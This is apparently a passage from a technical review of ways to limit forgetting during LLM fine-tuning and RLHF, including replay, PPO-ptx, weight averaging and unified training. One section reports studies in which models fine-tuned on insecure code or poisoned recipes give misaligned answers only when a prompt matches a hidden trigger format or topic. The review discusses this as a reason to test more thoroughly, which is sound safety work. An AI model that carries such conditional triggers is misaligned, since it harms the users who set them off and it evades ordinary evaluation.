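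The KL penalty made answers far more coherent but blocked much of the intended learning. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators and trained the model on the new rules. At the first level of difficulty with swapped meanings, the model solved 30% of problems after ordinary SFT, 29% with random ordinary data mixed in, and none with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The researchers applied it to the new training data, where the model has to change its predictions. Marek and colleagues applied theirs only to replay text, which leaves the model free to change on the new task.

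### Misbehaviour that mixing hides

Standard tests can make mixing look more effective than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resemble the code in the training data. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time.

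The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data were recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The model had apparently learned when to give misaligned answers, and the ordinary recipes helped it distinguish fish-related prompts from others.

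Training on good data afterwards has the same weakness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples is enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling code could still trigger it after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Kaczér and colleagues' questions would mostly miss such triggers. A developer who mixes in ordinary data therefore also has to test the model on prompts that share the format and subject of the narrow data.

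### Where mixing weakens the intended learning

Mixing can also weaken what a developer wants to teach the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained models of 1B to 1.7B parameters on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented false claims, such as ones about baking cakes, as fact. The training changed the models' internal activations even on unrelated text. When the researchers amplified this change, a model that was asked for a joke about a barista wrote about baking instead.

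Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced this bias substantially. With two web documents for each synthetic one, the amplified change hardly affected the models' output. But the web text also weakened the models' learning of the false claims. This effect was small in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the bias completely but clearly weakened the learning of the claims.

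A model may also have too little capacity for both kinds of data. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6M-parameter model on 100B tokens of text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on replayed text. With a weak penalty, the model learned Spanish but got worse at English, and with a strong one it kept its English but didn't reach the target loss in Spanish. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. Few developers would use a 6M model, but small models with very long pretraining are common, and for these, switching to a larger model may work better than adding more replay.

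## Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

RLHF can also erase earlier abilities. Developers can limit this forgetting by training on pretraining text during RLHF, much as they use replay in SFT. Ouyang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, PPO-ptx, while building InstructGPT. It uses the PPO algorithm for RLHF and adds a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text.

### What InstructGPT gained

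The InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. Labellers then compared responses to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Other labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

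InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a letter, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rephrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public datasets mostly test question answering and classification, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. A model can therefore become more useful to most customers while its scores on public tests fall, as happened with InstructGPT at first.

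### The alignment tax

After ordinary RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer (SQuADv2), questions that require counting or arithmetic on the facts in a passage (DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a description (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

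The table gives results for the 175B models. "PPO" means ordinary RLHF. The HellaSwag score is accuracy, and the other scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer or translation.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
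| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in pretraining text raised every score, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. With examples in the prompt, the SQuADv2 score recovered completely, while the DROP and translation scores recovered about three quarters of what they had lost. Without examples, the SQuADv2 and translation scores stayed more than four points below GPT-3's, and the DROP score regained only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost.

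Some of the DROP loss probably comes from the form of the model's answers. A 175B model trained only with SFT scored 15.8 on DROP without examples in the prompt, far below GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. It could still do the task once it had seen what an answer should look like. When a model has learned to reply in full sentences, its replies overlap less with a reference answer such as "25 to 44", even when they are right. Mixing in pretraining text wouldn't necessarily correct this, because that text doesn't show the model what form the test answers should take.

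### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The expression in the first brackets is the ordinary RLHF objective, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Suppose a summary of the letter receives a reward of 1.2, and its log-probability is −25 under the SFT model and −20 under the policy. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value InstructGPT used, the penalty is $0.02\times5 = 0.1$, which leaves 1.1.

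The last term is the pretraining objective again. $z$ is a passage drawn at random from the pretraining data, and the term grows as the policy gives the passage a higher probability. The policy generates no response to $z$, and the reward model does not score $z$. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term, and with $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary RLHF.

### One update

In each round of training, the policy generated responses to 512 prompts and the reward model scored them. The researchers then split the responses into eight groups of 64 and made one update with each group. The reward model had 6B parameters regardless of the policy's size.

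For each group of 64 responses, the program first computes the PPO gradient from the responses and their rewards, and stores it. It then takes 512 pretraining passages, eight for each response, and computes the gradient that would make those passages more probable. It multiplies this second gradient by 27.8 and adds it to the first, and the optimiser updates the model's parameters using the sum. The whole run had 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, so it made about 4,000 updates and used about two million pretraining passages.

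Adding the gradients can cancel most of the reward gradient for some parameters while leaving it unchanged for others. Suppose the reward gradient for one parameter is 3.0 and the pretraining gradient is 0.1 in the opposite direction. Multiplied by a weight of 27.8, the pretraining gradient becomes 2.78, so the sum is only 0.22 and the parameter hardly changes. If the pretraining gradient for another parameter is zero, the full reward gradient of 3.0 remains. The model can therefore still learn from rewards where this does little harm to its predictions of ordinary text.

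The text's influence relative to the rewards depends on the sizes of the two gradients as well as on $\gamma$, so a coefficient of 27.8 doesn't give the text 27.8 times as much influence. The gradients differ in size even before they are weighted, and their sizes depend on details such as whether the program sums or averages the loss over tokens. InstructGPT also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so a larger $\gamma$ mostly increases the text's share of each step rather than the size of the step. Developers therefore can't copy the number into a different training program and expect the same result.

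### How the researchers chose the settings

To choose the coefficient, Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3B models with a range of values and tested them on SQuADv2 and DROP. Values of 20 or more removed the declines in performance on both. Higher values also lowered the reward on validation prompts, but labellers' ratings of the responses hardly depended on the exact value. The researchers chose 27.8, which they found worked from 1.3B to 175B parameters. This suggests that a developer can tune the coefficient on a small model first.

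The number of passages per response also matters, because a small sample gives a noisy gradient. With four passages and the same coefficient, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. Preliminary runs with 32 passages got better ratings from labellers but took several times as long. The researchers compromised on eight passages, which doubled the training time compared with no mixing.

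Before RLHF, the team also mixed 10% pretraining data into the models' two epochs of SFT. Among mixes of 0%, 10% and 50%, only 10% stood out in labellers' ratings, though the differences were small.

Mixing made training more stable. Without it, all runs of the 1.3B and 6B models with a learning rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged, while runs with mixing were less sensitive to the learning rate. But mixing didn't prevent forgetting indefinitely. When the 1.3B model trained for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below them.

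### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

Strengthening the RLHF term that discourages the policy from changing is simpler than mixing in pretraining text, but it did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3B model with no pretraining text. They raised the term's coefficient, $\beta$, as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model.

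The reward falls because the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then renormalizes. Suppose a good summary has a starting probability of 0.2 and earns a reward 1 higher than every other summary. With $\beta = 2$, its odds rise by a factor of only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and its probability reaches 0.29, so under a penalty this strong the policy can learn little from the reward.

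It is less clear why the penalty also failed to protect the old abilities. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical. A plausible reason is that the penalty constrains only the policy's responses to RL prompts, not its behaviour on any other text.

Suppose that every RL prompt is in English, and that training raises the probability of the good summary from 0.2 to 0.6. The divergence on this prompt is

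$$0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

Many changes to the parameters could produce this result. One leaves translation intact, while another also cuts the probability of the right translation of a French sentence from 0.9 to 0.5. The KL penalty is $0.38\beta$ in both cases, because no RL prompt contains French. Raising $\beta$ penalises both changes equally, so it never favours the harmless one. However, if a pretraining passage contains the sentence and its translation, the second change reduces that passage's log-probability by about 0.59, which lowers the PPO-ptx objective.

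A later experiment fits this explanation. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method for training agents in which one model acts in a task and is also prompted separately to predict what will happen and revise its plans. Training never directly targeted some of these supporting roles, and the model gradually got worse at following their instructions until its score collapsed to zero in every run. A KL penalty on the supporting roles' outputs prevented the collapse, but the longer training this allowed brought little further improvement.

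This is consistent with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, even though that finding might suggest that a stronger penalty should work. They compared training methods that used no old text, and among such methods, a larger change on the new task usually comes with a larger change elsewhere. With PPO-ptx, the two changes need not go together, since it directly constrains the model on the other text while letting its responses to RL prompts change.

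The form of the constraint may matter less than the text it covers. In the SFT experiments with replay, a KL penalty on replayed text worked very well. Nobody seems to have compared InstructGPT's next-token term with a KL penalty on the same pretraining passages.

### What mixing gave up

Labellers liked the models about equally with and without mixing, except that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. Mixing hurt performance more clearly on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic scorer classified as both true and informative when the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers.

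| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| 6B | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175B | 25% | 75% | 69% |

The loss was largest in the smallest model, where it erased most of the gain from RLHF. Human raters judged the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so rewarding the model for predicting web text may well preserve them, and could preserve toxic language in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the pretraining text in the mixture but didn't test this.

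### Later experience with mixing

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes how Alibaba mixed pretraining text into RLHF for its first Qwen chat models, which had up to 14B parameters. The team found that a pretraining coefficient that was too large kept the model from learning what the reward model scored highly, while one that was too small hardly reduced the alignment tax. Mixing also worked only with far more pretraining data than RL data, which is consistent with InstructGPT's use of eight pretraining passages per response.

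The Qwen report's results on the KL penalty differ from InstructGPT's. With Qwen's reward model, a penalty of 0.04 was enough to prevent losses in common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, and only code and mathematics needed more than the penalty. InstructGPT's losses had been largest in reading comprehension and translation. The Qwen report gives no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. The reward model may be one reason, because some reward models change the policy less than others and so cause smaller losses.

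Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF without any pretraining text mixed in improved its 13B and 52B parameter models on general language tests, while its small models lost ability. But without mixing, InstructGPT's score on SQuADv2 with examples in the prompt fell by 10.8 points at 1.3B, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at 175B, so the largest model lost the most. The two companies used different prompts, reward models and starting checkpoints, and any of these could matter more than the number of parameters. A developer therefore has to measure the loss before deciding whether to use a remedy.

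### Averaging the weights

One remedy needs no pretraining text at all. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a model's parameters before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{RL}}$, and averaged them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RL}}$$

If a parameter was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.50 after, then with $\alpha = 0.4$ it becomes 0.38. A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each new value of $\gamma$ requires another run.

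Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA, a 3B model whose pretraining data are public. After instruction tuning, the researchers used rejection sampling to train it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model generated several responses to each prompt and was then trained on the response the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

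The researchers tried to limit this in several ways, such as stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and training only a small set of added parameters. All of these reduced both the tax and the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case, and it also beat a KL penalty in a separate test with PPO.

They then compared averaging with replay, using up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better on reading comprehension, but averaging did better on common-sense questions and translation. (The paper's introduction lists reading comprehension among the tests where averaging did better, which conflicts with its detailed results.) The researchers suspect that the replay sample, about 400 million tokens or 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small to cover some abilities well.

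This is good evidence for trying averaging first, but it doesn't show that averaging beats PPO-ptx as OpenAI used it. InstructGPT was trained with PPO and a separate coefficient for the pretraining text, whereas the replay comparison used rejection sampling and set the strength of replay by changing the amount of text. Lin and colleagues measured the tax from the instruction-tuned model, while Ouyang and colleagues measured it from GPT-3. Averaging back towards the instruction-tuned model can't recover an ability that instruction tuning had already damaged.

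Averaging the parameters of two models can produce a working model partly because both descend from the same parameters and remain fairly close. Lin and colleagues also argue that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so the average can draw on both. As a simplified example, suppose each model depends on one clue that fails 20% of the time. If the clues are different and fail independently, a model that can use either fails only 4% of the time. Averaging gains nothing if both models use the same clue. Their formal argument covers simple classifiers and predicts that averaging helps most where the two tasks need similar features.

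In a language model, those are probably the early layers, which handle things like word meanings. To test this, the researchers split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the early block raised both the reward and the scores on the old tasks.

They used this result to design a method that gives each block its own ratio. It keeps the mean ratio fixed and chooses the block ratios so that the averaged model assigns the highest probability to responses written by the fully trained model. This worked better than uniform averaging after rejection sampling, DPO and PPO, and for Zephyr, a 7B chat model trained with DPO. Splitting the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than splitting it into three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

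### Choosing the preference data

How much general ability a model loses also depends on which preference pairs it trains on. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for pairs that cause a lot of forgetting and teach little. They used DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured general ability as the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics.

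Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The first depends on how strongly the starting model already favours one of the responses. It takes the average log-probability per token of the preferred response and subtracts that of the rejected one:

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x)$$

If $\Delta p$ is large and positive, the model already favours the right response and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, the model has to change a lot to overturn a strong tendency. The risk score for Llama weights positive values three times as heavily as negative ones, so a pair with $\Delta p = 2$ has a risk of 1.5 and one with $\Delta p = -2$ has a risk of 0.5.

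The second part is the difference in length between the responses. DPO compares log-probabilities summed over tokens, so length can outweigh quality. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred response then gains $3 - 1 = 2$ over the rejected one, although the model has learned nothing about which is better. The third part compares the pair's vocabulary with that of general tasks. The model learned less about preferences from pairs whose words overlap heavily with those tasks.

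To check the scores, Kim and colleagues divided the preference data into fifths by each part of the score and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth. For the first part, general ability fell by 0.08 points in the model trained on the lowest-risk fifth, where $\Delta p$ is close to zero, and by 3.48 points in the model trained on the highest-risk fifth. For length, the drops were 0.38 and 2.19 points.

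They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table shows the results for Llama on harmlessness data. The last column is the rise in the share of test pairs where the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | General ability lost (points) | Gain in preference accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
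| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. Using a random 5% removed four fifths of the tax, and careful selection lowered it only slightly further. Selection mainly helped this model learn the preferences better. It did more to limit forgetting in Qwen, which lost 1.49 points with all the data, 0.70 with a random 5% and 0.13 with the chosen 5%.

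A developer with a large preference dataset can therefore start by training on a small random part of it. The results may not extend to RLHF with a reward model, where updates depend on new responses the policy generates throughout training rather than on a fixed set of pairs. Preference accuracy is also a limited measure of success, because a model can rank two existing responses correctly and still generate a poor one.

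### PTX losses in recent models

Developers now use the name "PTX loss" for more than the original method. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, 32B of them active for each token. During RL on a wide range of tasks, the developers added an auxiliary PTX loss on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. They report that the loss substantially improved generalisation, but they give no coefficient and no comparison with a run without the loss, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

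That description does not show that the samples came from the pretraining corpus. They may be documents, or prompts with good responses, in which case the extra term is SFT continued during RL. The difference affects which abilities the term protects.

| Text in the extra loss | What it is likely to protect | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random pretraining text | Many abilities, roughly in proportion to their share of the corpus | Abilities that are rare in the corpus |
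| Selected documents | The subjects the developer picked | Subjects the developer overlooked |
| SFT prompts and responses | The assistant's format and manner, and the tasks in the SFT data | Abilities that SFT data do not exercise |

Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains a French sentence with its English translation. InstructGPT's two million random passages would include about 200 of these. A developer who cares about translation could easily select 5,000 such passages, but would then have to think of every other ability worth selecting for.

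Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), gives an RL objective without a PTX term. The omission is only weak evidence that the company stopped using one, because the K2 report also left the term out of its main formula and described it separately. In both reports, the penalty in the formula measures the policy's distance from its own recent version rather than from the SFT model. As in Proximal SFT, such a penalty does not limit total drift, so a developer has more reason to anchor the model in some other way.

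The two reports show that a large lab was still using a descendant of PPO-ptx in 2025, with RL algorithms and rewards quite different from InstructGPT's. Both reports come from the same company, so they can't establish what most developers do.

Replay can also protect the skills that RL is training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual mathematics and coding problems while models of 3B to 8B parameters trained on those subjects. Under standard RL, the models lost the ability to solve some problems they had solved earlier, and never regained it. Adding replay reduced these losses, which an average score can hide because the model learns to solve other problems in the meantime.

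### Tuning the mixture

Before mixing in pretraining text, a developer should check whether RLHF alone causes an alignment tax by running it with a well-tuned KL penalty and comparing the result with both the base model and the SFT model. Some tests should include worked examples in the prompt, so that a change in answer style isn't mistaken for a lost ability. InstructGPT's labellers gave the best ratings when the KL coefficient $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings when it was 0 or 2, and the penalty still needed tuning after the researchers added pretraining text.

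If abilities have declined, averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF is the quickest remedy to try, because testing five or six values of the averaging weight $\alpha$ takes no further training. With DPO, training on fewer or better-chosen preference pairs is also worth trying. Mixing in pretraining text makes more sense when these remedies reduce reward too much, or when the abilities declined before RLHF.

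The developer needs varied text from the pretraining corpus or a close substitute, with some held back for testing. About eight passages per response is a reasonable start. To find a first value for the coefficient $\gamma$, the developer can measure the RLHF and pretraining gradients on a few batches and choose a value that makes their sizes similar, then try values several times larger and smaller on a small model. Matching the gradients only helps find the right range. The final choice should take into account old abilities, validation reward and human ratings together, since InstructGPT's validation reward fell at coefficients that made no difference to labellers' ratings.

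The following signs help in adjusting the settings.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out pretraining text rises throughout training | Too few passages, or too small a coefficient | More passages per response, then a larger coefficient |
| Most old abilities decline as reward rises | Too small a coefficient | A larger coefficient, or a shorter run |
| One old ability declines while the loss on general text stays flat | The text rarely exercises that ability | Add text that does |
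| Reward and human ratings both stay well below those of a run without mixing | Too large a coefficient | A smaller coefficient |
| The model continues the user's text instead of answering | Too large a coefficient | A smaller coefficient, or some SFT data in the mixture |
| Common misconceptions or toxic language return | The text contains them | Filter the text, or reduce the coefficient |

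## Training on text and rewards in the same run

PPO-ptx adds a text term to an RL objective, and Bansal and colleagues averaged separate SFT and RL updates. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead propose dropping the boundaries between stages. In their approach, called unified training, the model trains on a changing mixture of general text, demonstrations and its own successful answers, with the same loss for all three. This is possible because one form of RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

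### RL as a form of text prediction

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is either right, with a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0. The model's chance of success is

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Ordinary RL maximises the average of this chance over prompts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of its logarithm instead, a method they call MaxRL. The gradient of $\log p_\theta$ is the gradient of $p_\theta$ divided by $p_\theta$, and the gradient of any probability $\pi$ is $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log\pi$. Therefore

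$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The fraction defines a new distribution, $\pi_\theta^+$, which gives wrong responses zero probability and scales up the probabilities of correct ones by the same factor so that they sum to one. When $y$ is a demonstration, SFT follows the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, known as the score. A MaxRL step is therefore an SFT step on the model's own correct answers.

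No policy that is always correct is closer to the current model than $\pi_\theta^+$. As *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes, any such policy $q$ satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta^+) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\theta^+$. The second is the minimum shift from the earlier example with answers A and B.

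### Eight attempts at one prompt

Suppose a program accepts any summary of the landlord's letter that gives the day and the hours and tells the tenant to be home. The model writes eight summaries, and two pass. The estimated success rate is $2/8 = 0.25$, so each passing summary gets a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$ and the other six get zero. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two that passed, the update is

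$$\tfrac{1}{8}(4s_1+4s_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1+s_2)$$

MaxRL's update is the plain average of $s_1$ and $s_2$, as if a person had supplied both samples as demonstrations. The simplest form of ordinary RL gives each a weight of 1, so its update is $\tfrac{1}{8}(s_1+s_2)$, which is the average multiplied by the success rate. In ordinary RL, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets one-fiftieth the weight of a prompt that it solves half the time. With enough samples, MaxRL weights the two prompts equally.

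As with GRPO, a prompt has no effect when every sample fails. Allowing for this, the average update from $N$ samples is

$$\text{pass@}N\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. Because MaxRL also rewards pass@k at larger k, it should be less prone to sharpening. Tajwar and colleagues trained 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models on about 50,000 math problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model trained with MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and a version trained with GRPO.

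### One loss for every source

Unified training minimises

$$L_t(\theta) = -\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{s,t}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D_{s,t}$ is the data from source $s$ at step $t$ and $\lambda_{s,t}$ is its share of the mixture. Conventional training is the special case in which one source at a time has a share of 1. In the training program, the sources differ only in the weights on their tokens.

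| Source | Weight on prompt tokens | Weight on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General text | No prompt | 1 |
| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 |
| The model's correct answers | 0 | 1 ÷ estimated success rate |
| The model's wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

The program divides the total loss by the number of non-prompt tokens in the batch, including those in wrong answers. A source's influence therefore depends on its share of the tokens, whereas PPO-ptx has a separate coefficient to tune. Song and colleagues compared the shared loss with a fixed coefficient on the same data and found that neither was consistently better. The fixed coefficient often did better on one set of tasks, but its best value varied.

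The derivation requires right-or-wrong rewards, a model that sometimes succeeds, and answers from the current model. In practice, some machines generate answers with a recent copy of the model while others continue training it. In the batches that Song and colleagues inspected, the copy was 12 to 44 updates old. Training on the copy's correct answers is still SFT, but the update is no longer exactly the gradient of the current model's log success rate. PPO's clipping and the usual KL penalty may not fit the derivation either.

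### A test on logic puzzles

For a controlled test, Song and colleagues pretrained 124M-parameter models on 20B tokens of general text. They also wrote a program to produce 796,175 worked solutions (about 510M tokens) to logic puzzles about which floor of a tower each person lives on. The solutions show how to find the person on the highest floor and how to look up somebody's best friend, but they never combine the two, as in "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". Such combinations first appeared in the RL problems.

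The staged models finished pretraining, trained on the worked solutions alone for one, two or four passes, and then went through RL. In the unified runs, the researchers mixed the solutions into the last fifth of pretraining, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens. They then added 4 to 64 solutions to every RL update, alongside 512 answers from the model. Both kinds of model used MaxRL. The table shows the single-attempt accuracy of four models just before RL.

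| Model before RL | Loss on general text | General benchmarks | Puzzles like the solutions | Puzzles with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2.537 | 42.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unified, most solutions | 2.540 | 42.0% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Staged, best after RL | 12.356 | 35.0% | 87% | 1.9% |
| Staged, least forgetting | 4.135 | 38.5% | 65% | 2.1% |

Before RL, the staged models scored higher on both kinds of puzzle, but RL reversed the order. After RL, the best staged model solved 24.5% of puzzles with 8 or 9 people on its first attempt. In separate runs that also trained on puzzles with 10 or 11 people, staged models reached 16.9% on those puzzles and 5.6% on puzzles with 12 people, which no model had trained on. The best unified mixtures scored higher in all three cases. The staged model that forgot least had the best score on new combinations before RL and the worst after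 it, which also suggests that accuracy before RL does not reliably predict accuracy after it.

The comparison favours unified training in two ways. Song and colleagues picked the best of 25 unified mixtures but only the best of six staged recipes, which gave unified training more chances of a lucky result. The staged recipes also included no general text alongside the worked solutions, although midtraining usually does. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 on general text, so the staged model with a loss of 12.4 had become worse than uniform guessing. A staged recipe that replayed general text would be a much stronger baseline. The retention results mainly show that mixing the two kinds of data is better than switching between them, as Liu and colleagues had found for midtraining. They are weaker evidence about whether training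 in stages is harmful.

For puzzle sizes that appeared in RL, staged training had the best accuracy at intermediate compute budgets, while unified training had the best accuracy at the smallest and largest ones. The paper is inconsistent about coverage, with staged training ahead in the main text and unified training ahead at small and large budgets in an appendix. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training was ahead on both accuracy and coverage at almost every budget.

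In another test, the researchers added a little general text during RL. This lowered the loss on general text in all eight configurations, in one of them from 2.613 to 2.546, but accuracy and coverage on the puzzles fell in most of them.

### Mathematics with a realistic mixture

Song and colleagues' larger tests used a 0.76B-parameter model that had been pretrained on 355B tokens and then midtrained on 18B. They trained it with RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems while mixing in text from a 240M-token corpus of web pages, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. In the staged version, they trained the model on this corpus first and then with RL.

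| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@32 | Coding, pass@1 | Science questions | Change in loss on midtraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 57.7% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 0 |
| RL, no text | 24.8% | 68.9% | 20.3% | 50.2% | +0.074 |
| RL, 0.5% text | 24.3% | 68.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | −0.087 |
| RL, 2% text | 24.0% | 69.6% | 15.4% | 67.0% | −0.127 |
| RL, 5% text | 23.9% | 69.7% | 15.9% | 65.1% | −0.147 |
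| Staged | 24.2% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 53.0% | +0.047 |

Mixing text and rewards in the same run made little difference to mathematics results. It greatly improved science results but removed the four-point coding gain that RL on mathematics produced alone. Staged training did better on coding than any mixture. The loss on midtraining text fell below its starting value because the model was still learning from that kind of text, so the gains from mixing come partly from new learning and not only from preventing forgetting.

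Part of the coding loss came from the timing of the text. A text share that started at 2% and fell to zero by the halfway point gave a coding score of 18.9%, compared with 16.5% for a constant share with the same 0.5% average. The science score was also slightly higher, at 64.3%, but less of the improvement in text loss remained. The text's content mattered too. With a constant share, removing the main code sources from the corpus raised the coding score to 18.7%, while replacing them with tested Python answers did not raise it.

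The retention benefits do not depend on MaxRL and seem to come from the text. With 2% text and REINFORCE, a simple form of ordinary RL, the model scored 71.7% on the science questions and its text loss fell by 0.157, both better than with MaxRL. REINFORCE also had slightly higher accuracy in mathematics (24.8%) but lower pass@32 (67.7%), so MaxRL seems mainly to improve coverage.

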